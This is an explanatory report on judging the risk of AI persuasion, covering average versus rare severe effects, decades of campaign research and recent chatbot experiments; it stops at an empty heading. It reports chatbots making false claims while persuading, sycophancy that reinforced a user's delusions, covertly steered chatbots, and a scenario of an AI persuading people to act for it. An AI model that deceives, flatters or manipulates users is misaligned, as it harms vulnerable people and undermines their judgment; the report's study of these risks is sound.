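# Small average effects and rare severe harms: how to judge the risk of AI persuasion

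## Why can a small average effect and a serious harm occur together?

AI persuasion is the influence that conversational AI systems have on what people believe, prefer or do. Concern about it grew as large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became able to sustain an argument and answer objections. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this influence is, partly because the evidence seems inconsistent.

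Experiments leave little doubt that AI conversations can change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked about politics with one of 19 language models, and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), leading models moved people further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their position during everyday use, and that position barely moved. Meanwhile, families who blame ChatGPT for deaths have sued OpenAI in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026). In *Substance-induced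 manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

A small average effect and a serious harm can occur together. To understand how, we need to be clear about what counts as persuasion, what counts as harm, and what an average measures.

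### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from coercion, which works through threats or irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. People can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. It includes both rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which deceives people or bypasses their reasoning. For example, a chatbot persuades rationally when it sets out the costs of a policy and links to the figures. Inventing those figures would be manipulation, as would playing on a lonely user's fear of losing the chatbot's company.

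Writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, limits the term to offering reasons that people can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, uses it more broadly to include deception, relationship-building and capturing attention. The broader definition is more practical for judging risk, because an opinion scale shows the same change whether a true or a false statistic caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made their models more persuasive also made the models' claims less accurate. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion through reasons is hard to separate from manipulation in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about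 their body.

On many philosophical accounts, manipulation wrongs a person even when it turns out well, because it fails to respect their capacity to decide. El-Sayed and colleagues call this a process harm. An outcome harm is damage that follows from what the person then believes or does, and honest argument can cause it too. For example, someone may accept good reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Advice to track calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight.

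A change of mind is not in itself evidence of harm. People pay for coaching because they want someone to change their habits. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI substantially weakened belief in conspiracy theories, which most people would count as a benefit. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask anyone who alleges harm to specify the adverse outcome and then examine how AI use relates to it.

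Serious harm may also occur with almost no measurable change in attitude. El-Sayed and colleagues count reinforcing a belief as persuasion, as well as changing one. If a chatbot agrees with a person who is already certain of a delusion, surveys before and after the conversation may show no change, because the person's first answer was already at the top of the scale. The harm would come from what the person did next, or from the help they refused.

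### What an average effect measures

The individual effect of a conversation is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the opinion a person holds after the conversation and Y(0) is the opinion the same person would have held at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because the person either had the conversation or did not. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) therefore treats causal inference as a problem of missing data. The person's opinion before the conversation is an imperfect substitute for Y(0), because the news, or having already answered the question once, may have shifted the second answer.

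Random assignment avoids the difficulty by estimating the average effect instead of each person's effect. Researchers use the equivalent of a coin toss to decide who has the persuasive conversation (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough participants, the two groups are similar in age, politics, mood and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Subtracting the control group's mean opinion from the treatment group's then gives an estimate of the average effect, which is the mean of all the individual effects.

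Hackenburg and colleagues calculated their effects in this way. They ran a survey experiment, in which researchers pay participants, assign them a message or conversation, and question them afterwards and often beforehand. Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment, a randomised study in the course of people's ordinary activity. This difference affects exposure, meaning whether and how often a persuasive message reaches someone, because a survey experiment more or less guarantees that it does.

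The results in this report are in percentage points or standard deviations (SD). A percentage point can mean one step on a scale from 0 to 100, as in the 12 points above, or one person in every hundred. If support for a proposal rises from 40% to 41% of voters, it rises by one percentage point, even if no voter moved by exactly one step on a scale. The SD measures how spread out people's answers are, and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales. An effect of 1 SD is as large as the typical distance between a person's answer and the mean. The eight weeks of covert argument produced an effect of 0.034 SD, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale.

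### Two groups with the same average

Suppose two groups of 10,000 people talk with a chatbot and then answer a question on a 100-point scale. In group A, every person moves 1 point. In group B, 200 people move 50 points and the other 9,800 do not move.

| | Average effect | People who move more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10,000 × 1 ÷ 10,000 = 1 point | 0 |
| Group B | 200 × 50 ÷ 10,000 = 1 point | 200 |

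An experimenter who compared each group's mean with a control group's would get the same result for both. If answers on the scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, that result would be 0.04 SD, close to the figure from the field experiment. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the field experiment's participants were more like group A or group B.

Whether the difference matters depends on how damage grows with movement. If every point of movement did the same small amount of damage, the groups would be equally badly off, with 10,000 points of movement in each, and the average would be enough to measure the harm. Suppose instead that the question is about a prescribed medicine, and that people stop taking it only if they move more than 30 points. Nobody in group A stops, but 200 people in group B do. If h(x) is the damage done to a person who moves x points, total harm is the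 sum of h(x) over everyone's individual effect. The average determines that sum only when h is a straight line, which it probably isn't for severe harms.

Statisticians call effects that differ between people varying effects, or "heterogeneous treatment effects". *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) plots several patterns of effects that share one average. In one, the effect is the same for everybody, as in group A; in another it is usually zero and occasionally large, as in group B. In another pattern, effects vary so much that some people move in the opposite direction, so a favourable average can hide harm. The paper gives the example of a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55% of patients. Among 1,000 patients, the drug may have saved 250 and harmed none, or it may have saved 350 and killed 100.

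A small average fits group A, group B and any mixture of the two equally well, so none of this is a reason to assume that a group like B produced it.

### Where harm can concentrate

Rare severe harm, which some writers call "tail harm", is serious damage that affects a very small share of users or occurs in only a few settings. It can happen in three ways, each of which requires different evidence.

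Some people are more susceptible to persuasion than others. El-Sayed and colleagues list age, mental health, personality, knowledge of the subject and the timing of a message among the factors that research has linked to susceptibility. A reply that has little effect on one user could strongly affect another who is in the middle of a manic episode. It is sensible to look for such people in the data, but Li and colleagues warn that badly designed subgroup comparisons produce unreliable findings.

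Exposure can be just as uneven. Group B's result could arise even if nobody in it is unusually susceptible. If one user in fifty has a certain conversation, and that conversation moves anybody who has it by 50 points, the average over all users is again 1 point. Repetition may also produce a large effect in a few users, but more slowly. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each sympathetic answer is acceptable on its own, but together they may make other explanations harder for the user to consider.

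Susceptibility and heavy use may be hard to separate. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with features of the chatbot, including sycophancy (its tendency to agree with or flatter the user), to contribute to delusional thinking. They call the mechanism provisional. Distress may also come first and lead to heavy use, in which case hours spent with a chatbot would partly measure how unwell its users already were.

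In some settings, changing one person's mind, or many people's minds slightly, is enough to do great damage, even if nobody involved is fragile or heavily exposed. El-Sayed and colleagues identify political, legal and financial contexts as sensitive. Group A's one-point shift was harmless in the medicine example, but it could decide a close vote. If the group's answers are spread evenly along the scale and people vote according to which side of the midpoint they are on, the shift moves about 100 of the 10,000 people across it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system that cannot yet act in the world by itself persuades people to act for it. One person with the right access might be enough. If that person moved the full 100 points and the other 9,999 did not move, the average effect would be 0.01 points.

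### Two disputed inferences

One argument from this evidence is that a small average effect means a small risk. Tadepalli contrasts the strong effects in studies with the absence of evidence for AI persuasion in the real world, and Simon argues that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, but add that this does not make AI persuasion harmless. These writers are mostly concerned with politics, where the sum of many opinions decides the outcome. The argument becomes contentious when someone applies it to every harm that a conversation might do.

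The other argument infers a large risk from rare tragedies. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's lawsuit alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs who brought new claims against the company in one week of October. A court can decide such a claim without knowing how common the injury is, but this argument treats the cases as a sign of danger to users in general.

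How much reports of harm can show depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome would occur without the treatment. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year. A chatbot with ten million users would then have 3,000 users with a first episode every year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of their conversations would be alarming to read. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, therefore treats reports of psychosis during chatbot use as a source of hypotheses about mechanisms, not as proof of cause. But if the chatbot raised the rate to 4 in 10,000, there would be 1,000 additional episodes a year.

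## Why did research on earlier media and campaigns find small effects?

Velez and colleagues liken the effect of their covert chatbot to that of campaign advertisements, which political scientists also describe as small. Researchers have reported small effects since the 1940s for newspapers, radio, television, leaflets and visits to voters' homes. These "minimal-effects" findings, that campaigns and mass media change few people's minds, are a good reason to expect little from AI persuasion in politics. Whether they apply to AI depends on why the effects were small, since a chatbot may not face the same obstacles.

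### The voter studies of the 1940s

Between the world wars, academics mostly studied propaganda by analyzing individual messages. They feared its influence but, as Mutz (2012) recounts in *The Great Divide*, did not document any. Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet (1948) ran a more systematic test during the American presidential campaign of 1940. For *The People's Choice*, they interviewed the same 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month for seven months. The repeated interviews showed who had changed sides, which separate polls can't show because switches in opposite directions offset each other.

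According to Mutz, only 8% of people changed their minds between May and the November election, and they had paid very little attention to political media. Most voters who followed the campaign closely were already committed. In 2008, too, between 70% and 80% of partisans knew how they would vote well before the general election campaign began.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues concluded that the campaign had affected voters even though it converted few of them to the other side. Besides conversion, they described activation, in which a campaign turns someone's existing leanings into a decision, and reinforcement, in which it keeps a decided voter loyal. Later work from Lazarsfeld's group at Columbia University tried to explain why conversion was so rare. People choose what to pay attention to, interpret it in line with what they already think, and forget much of the rest. In *Personal Influence*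 (1955), a study of Decatur, Illinois, Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld added that ideas from the media often reach people through acquaintances who follow the news and pass on their own version of it.

Joseph Klapper drew this research together in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), which became the standard statement of minimal effects. Klapper also specified conditions under which the media could influence people directly, as Katz (1987) points out in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*.

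Everyone in the Erie County study lived through the same campaign, so Lazarsfeld and colleagues had no control group and could not know how many voters would have drifted away from their party without the campaign. The study also covered only one county in one year. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, by Lowery and De Fleur, describes later criticism that the study's conclusions do not apply to all mass communication.

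### Randomised tests of real campaigns

Field experiments supply the missing control group. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 of them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise studies. The campaigns had tried to win votes by mail, phone, home visits, leaflets, television or online advertising. Contact within two months of a general election raised the vote for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such a contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic figure is one in 175.

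That average depends heavily on a single mail experiment, which was by far the most precise in the set and estimated an effect of 0.01 points. Evidence on face-to-face conversation was much weaker, although conversation seems to be the best way to raise turnout. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine studies of their own in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers to people's homes.

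In the field experiments, voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, which made them less likely to connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then knocked on their doors, gave everyone who answered the same opening, and either made the case for a candidate or delivered a placebo message. The comparison included only people who answered the door, so a failure to reach voters could not explain a small effect.

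The experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign gave an average effect of −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of roughly two points. When Kalla and Broockman combined all their studies from those two months with the earlier ones on personal contact, they estimated an effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. These data fit well with both no effect and an effect on one voter in a hundred.

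The canvassers could persuade voters in other kinds of contest. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week after the visits. Other campaigns moved votes on ballot measures, in which the public decides a policy question directly, by an average of 3.2 points. The average for primaries was 4.5 points, though its uncertainty interval included zero.

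In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on 49 individual advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, 34,000 Americans watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, and then answered a short survey. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it targeted by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, almost exactly as much as Velez and colleagues' chatbot moved its users through eight weeks of covert argument. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Coppock and colleagues also looked for kinds of voter or advertisement with much larger effects, and found little sign of them.

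Their experiments also suggest why single studies can give a different impression. With 1,000 or 2,000 people a week, the estimates vary noticeably from week to week by chance alone. If journals had published only the statistically significant results on candidate ratings, readers would have seen one advertisement that worked very well and three that backfired, and might have developed a theory to explain the difference.

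Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested advertising outside a survey by randomising digital advertisements across voting precincts. These advertisements, too, had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote, although they appeared more than 1.1 million times.

### Why so few people change their minds

The political scientist John Zaller offered an influential explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message can change someone's mind only if the person receives it (notices and understands it) and then accepts it. The chance of a change is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. Interest in politics makes people more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept one from the other side, because they know more counterarguments and can tell when a message conflicts with their loyalties.

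Suppose that people who ignore politics have a 10% chance of receiving a message and a 20% chance of accepting it if they do. Then 2% of them change their minds. Among people who follow politics a little, 50% receive it and 10% of those accept it, so 5% change. Among close followers, 90% receive it but only 1% of those accept it, so fewer than 1% change. If the three groups are equally large, half the population receives the message and fewer than 3% change their minds.

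In the experiments, almost everybody received the message. The canvassers spoke to voters in person, and between 92% and 95% of the people Coppock and colleagues assigned to see campaign advertisements reported seeing one. The effects were still small, probably mostly because people did not accept the message.

Kalla and Broockman give two reasons why acceptance is rare just before a general election. By then, voters have heard most of the arguments from both sides and have kept the information they care about. They can also rely on party labels, and fewer of them than in the past hold views that pull them towards the other party. Competition between campaigns cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the primaries and ballot measures in the meta-analysis were competitive too. Those contests lack the party labels that distinguish candidates in a general election.

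An exception from Oregon fits this account. Before the 2008 Senate election, a pro-choice group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator was not consistently pro-choice. The group sent them letters saying so, which moved their votes by 3.9 points. The information was new to many of these voters, and they had good reason to accept it. Kalla and Broockman warn that the result could be a fluke, and few campaigns can afford to survey voters individually before writing to them.

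Even when a message works, the effect may not last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that each measured a campaign's effect more than once. The figures below are in percentage points, and only those in the first column of results differ reliably from zero.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
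| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Zaller's account helps explain the decay. People asked for an opinion often have no settled answer, so they rely on the considerations that come to mind, and a recent message comes to mind easily. A few weeks later, other considerations have taken its place. A survey taken straight after a message, far from any election, will therefore tend to find a larger effect than one taken on election day. But all four campaigns were general elections, and persuasion may last longer elsewhere. In the Philadelphia primary, the estimated effect was still nine points in the final week, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

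### What the early studies did not measure

In *Media Sociology*, Gitlin (1978) argued that Lazarsfeld's followers had treated short-run effects as important largely because they could measure them. They looked for changes in attitudes or behaviour after particular messages, and did not ask how broadcasting influences which issues count as political, which opinions seem normal and which possibilities nobody discusses. If the media mainly keep things as they are, a finding that few people changed their minds does not show that the media have little influence.

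Katz replied that the findings about short campaigns remained valid, and that the critics had mistaken them for conclusions about the media as a whole. Gitlin had quoted several passages in which Katz and Lazarsfeld warned against this mistake and predicted stronger long-run effects. Katz also asked how anyone could test the claim that society would change faster without the media. This is a serious problem for Gitlin, because the test requires a similar society without mass media for comparison. But if nobody can measure such an effect, the campaign experiments cannot rule it out either.

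Researchers have had more success with narrower questions. Agenda-setting occurs when news coverage makes an issue seem more important, and priming occurs when people then judge politicians by that issue. A candidate with a strong record on crime could gain votes from months of crime reporting even if nobody's opinion about crime changed. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, describe a consensus in the 1980s and 1990s that news influences both what people think about and how they think about it. Mutz considers such effects real but subtle and indirect, and still thinks the media's direct effect on vote choice is marginal at most.

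Bennett and Iyengar expected effects to become harder to find again, for new reasons. In the 1940s, parties, churches and unions helped people interpret the news. By 2008, many people had drifted away from such groups and could choose from many channels, including those that already suited them. Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason objected in 2010 that strengthening an attitude is also an effect. In their rejoinder, *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, Bennett and Iyengar repeated their concern that news audiences increasingly select themselves. If they are right, an experiment that assigns people a message provides little evidence about what happens when people choose their own, and chatbot users usually choose the subject.

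Researchers disagreed partly because they meant different things by "powerful". Katz lists several of these meanings, including a small influence on very many people and a large influence on a few, such as those who imitate suicides they have read about in the news. The share of voters who switch candidates is a reasonable test of whether the media can change a great many minds, but it doesn't measure how often people imitate suicides.

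### When small effects add up

Researchers often judge a cause by how much variance it explains, meaning the share of the differences in an outcome that it accounts for. The psychologist Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, used baseball to show how misleading this can be. Suppose major league batters get a hit in 27% of their turns on average (μ = 0.270), and that the standard deviation of their true averages is 2.5 percentage points (σ = 0.025). The share of variance in a single turn that skill explains is then

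σ² ÷ μ(1 − μ) = 0.000625 ÷ 0.1971 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. When Abelson asked staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department to guess the figure, their median answer was 25%.

Skill matters in baseball because players bat hundreds of times. Over a season, luck tends to average out but differences in skill remain. By the same figures, if each turn is independent, skill explains about 61% of the variance in batting averages over 500 turns. Abelson names advertising as another process in which effects might accumulate, so a single study could grossly understate its influence. The argument applies only if the effect is reliably different from zero and has a real chance to accumulate.

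The biostatistician James Hanley replied in an unpublished 1986 draft that there was little paradox. Whether a single event will happen is hard to predict even when we know the odds, so the variance explained is bound to be low. This makes the measure especially unsuitable for rare harms. As *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* notes, aspirin roughly halved the risk of a heart attack in one analysis but explained only 0.11% of the variance. In the earlier illustration, a chatbot raises the rate of first psychotic episodes from 3 to 4 in 10,000. If half the population used it, it would explain less than 0.001% of the variance in who had an episode.

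How much persuasion accumulates depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose someone sees one advertisement a week, each of which moves their rating of a candidate by 0.05 points, and a share r of the effect survives from one week to the next. The total effect levels off at 0.05 ÷ (1 − r), which is 0.5 points if 90% survives each week and 0.05 points if nothing does. The effect of the television campaign in Texas disappeared within a week, which suggests that r is close to zero.

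This does not settle what a whole campaign can do. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement on people who had already lived through months of them, and Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect might add up. A direct test would require a campaign to stop advertising in places chosen at random. No candidate will willingly do that, according to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?*

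### A one-point shift in a close election

As with group A's one-point shift, a small effect can also decide a close vote without building up in any one person. Suppose a million people vote, 503,000 for candidate A and 497,000 for candidate B. If something persuades one voter in a hundred to switch from A to B, that is 10,000 people, and B wins by 14,000 votes. Even 3,001 switches would have been enough, because each one takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

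The measured effects of campaign contact are smaller than this. If B's campaign reaches half the voters and has the average effect that Kalla and Broockman estimate for general elections, 0.13 points, it wins over 650 people and A's lead falls from 6,000 to 4,700. At the top of their interval, 0.55 points, it wins over 2,750 people and A still wins by 500 votes. The average effect is larger for ballot measures, at 3.2 points. That would move 16,000 of the 500,000 voters reached, enough to overturn a lead of almost 32,000.

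Opposing campaigns may cancel each other's effects. If one campaign wins over 10,000 voters and the other wins back 10,000, the result is the same as if neither had campaigned. Zaller believed this happens all the time. As Mutz explains his view, the media persuade a great many people in both directions, and a candidate who stopped advertising would lose by a landslide. Zaller looked for evidence in congressional races where one side had far more money. Mutz replies that the candidate with more money is usually more popular to begin with.

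The field experiments are evidence against the idea that each message has a large effect which the other side then cancels. An opponent who does not know which voters are in the treatment group cannot send extra replies to them alone, so a large effect would still appear as a difference between the treatment and control groups. Kalla and Broockman found no such difference near general elections. But their experiments varied one contact and left the rest of both campaigns in place, so they cannot show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning.

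When both sides do persuade people, the election result depends on how many more people one side persuades than the other. If A's campaign wins back only 6,000 of the 10,000 voters, B wins by 2,000. Rival campaigns can usually see each other's advertisements and respond. They would find it much harder to respond to a company that covertly steered its own chatbot, because they might not know about it.

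## How far do AI conversations move the people who take part in experiments?

Chatbots in experiments often move people by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. That is large by the standards of campaign research, where advertisements and doorstep visits rarely move general-election voters by as much as one point.

The largest body of evidence comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a British political issue and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the same statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. Many took part in more than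 one experiment, so the total of 76,977 participants represents 42,357 different people.

A conversation moved opinion towards the model's side by an average of 9.4 points across all the models and methods, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with that side at the start. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier illustration, 9.4 points is about 0.38 SD, eleven times the effect of eight weeks with the covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested.

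Much of the effect did not depend on conversation. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but that study was smaller, and a difference of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

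### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues studied which features of a chatbot most affect how persuasive it is. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.

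The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. A second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move the other person. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the person most. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for openly available models, but only 0.6 points for the most advanced commercial ones. At best, post-training for persuasion raised a model's effect by 51%. The training made a small open model that could run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o, so a company's restrictions on its own chatbot would not stop a determined campaigner.

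Each model also received one of eight instructions at random. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than those given the simple instruction. Personalisation, which gave the model details such as the participant's initial opinion, age and politics, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

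Facts probably persuade partly through their quantity. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved participants by an average of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

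People may not have been persuaded by the false claims themselves. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may just make more mistakes. Still, nearly a third of the claims participants were given were wrong.

### Candidates in three national elections

People may give up an opinion about a policy more easily than a preference for a candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI conversations changed people's preferences for candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100.

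Each figure below is the gap between people whose chatbot supported one candidate and people whose chatbot supported the other. It combines movement in both directions, so if both chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by half the gap.

| Election | Participants | Gap in points | Gap when the model could not use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
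| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The American result is not clearly larger than the effect of an advertisement. Across all participants, each chatbot accounted for about 1.4 points of the gap, while the advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved ratings by the equivalent of about 1.2 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* puts the result at about four times the effect of advertisements in 2016 and 2020, but the shifts it cites are among people who had favoured the other candidate.

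The Canadian and Polish results are harder to reconcile with earlier research. Lin and colleagues collected them in the last week or two before the elections, when party labels and months of argument should have left few voters open to persuasion. The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians whose chatbot supported Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported Pierre Poilievre. But people gave these answers minutes after the conversation, and the study does not show how they voted.

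Withholding facts cut the gap by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Lin and colleagues decided at random which models could use facts, so this result is better evidence that facts persuade than the link the British experiments found between claims and opinion change. In Poland they also tested a chatbot without personalisation, which did about as well, although the estimate was imprecise.

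*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement. In the study, 5,267 people answered questions about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage, some after talking with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others after watching an advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The effects of the chatbot and the advertisement differed by 0.001 percentage points. This suggests that some of the gap between chatbots and advertising in other research comes from comparing experiments about policies with experiments about famous politicians.

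### AI against debaters and canvassers

A fairer test of AI puts human persuaders in the same setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which a computer matched participants live with either a person or a model. Nobody told participants which one they were talking to. The first three experiments covered ten British policies, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

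The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters from world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win bonuses of £1,000. AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on average, and the debaters moved it by about six points less. Some debaters then had coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at important moments. They improved but still persuaded people less than the AI did.

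The researchers also limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long as they did before replying.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | 0 |

When slowed to human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and people said they had learned less from it. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the quantity of information matters, although slowing a chatbot also changes how it feels to talk to. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

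The third experiment brought in 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They moved opinion by 6.9 points. AI moved it by 5.9 points more than they did, so its effect was roughly twice theirs. By contrast, Kalla and Broockman found that visits from American canvassers had almost no effect on voters close to a general election, though the people, the country and the questions all differed. If human canvassers can move opinion by 6.9 points in a text chat about policy, a good part of the large effects in AI experiments probably comes from the setting.

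The setting may also have made the humans less persuasive. They could not paste in prepared text or speak aloud, and they did not know the people they were trying to persuade. A friend or family doctor might do better.

### Opinions and actions

People can change their rating on an opinion scale without giving anything up, so researchers have begun to measure what people do. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for years, or with an AI about something unrelated. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

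Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. In two experiments with 14,779 people in all, talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Despite the large increase in signing, average support for the petitions rose only modestly in the second experiment, by 0.15 standard deviations.

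Hackenburg and colleagues found little relationship between a conversation's effect on support and its effect on signing. They compared 15 versions of the conversation in the first petition experiment and eight in the second, each with a different model or prompt. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

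These correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few versions. By a standard approximation, the first is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The results for particular prompts are more informative. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to gain signatures, at 16.2 points. The best way to gain signatures, at 23.7 points, was a prompt that let the model combine all the techniques, including appeals to emotion and help with planning when and how to act.

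The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. Opinions changed mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already supports a petition only needs a reason to sign it now.

An average change in opinion can therefore be a poor guide to what people will do. Suppose 1,000 people consider a petition, half of them supporters and half opponents. Chatbot A moves every opponent 20 points towards support, but not far enough for anyone to sign. Chatbot B changes no opinions but gets 100 supporters to sign. The average change in opinion would be 10 points for A and zero for B, although only B changed what anyone did.

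The same problem could arise with more serious decisions, such as whether to keep taking a prescribed medicine. Nobody has shown this in an experiment, and signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus is far easier than most decisions that could ruin a life. But the petition results mean we cannot assume that a small effect on opinion implies a small effect on behaviour.

### How long the effects last

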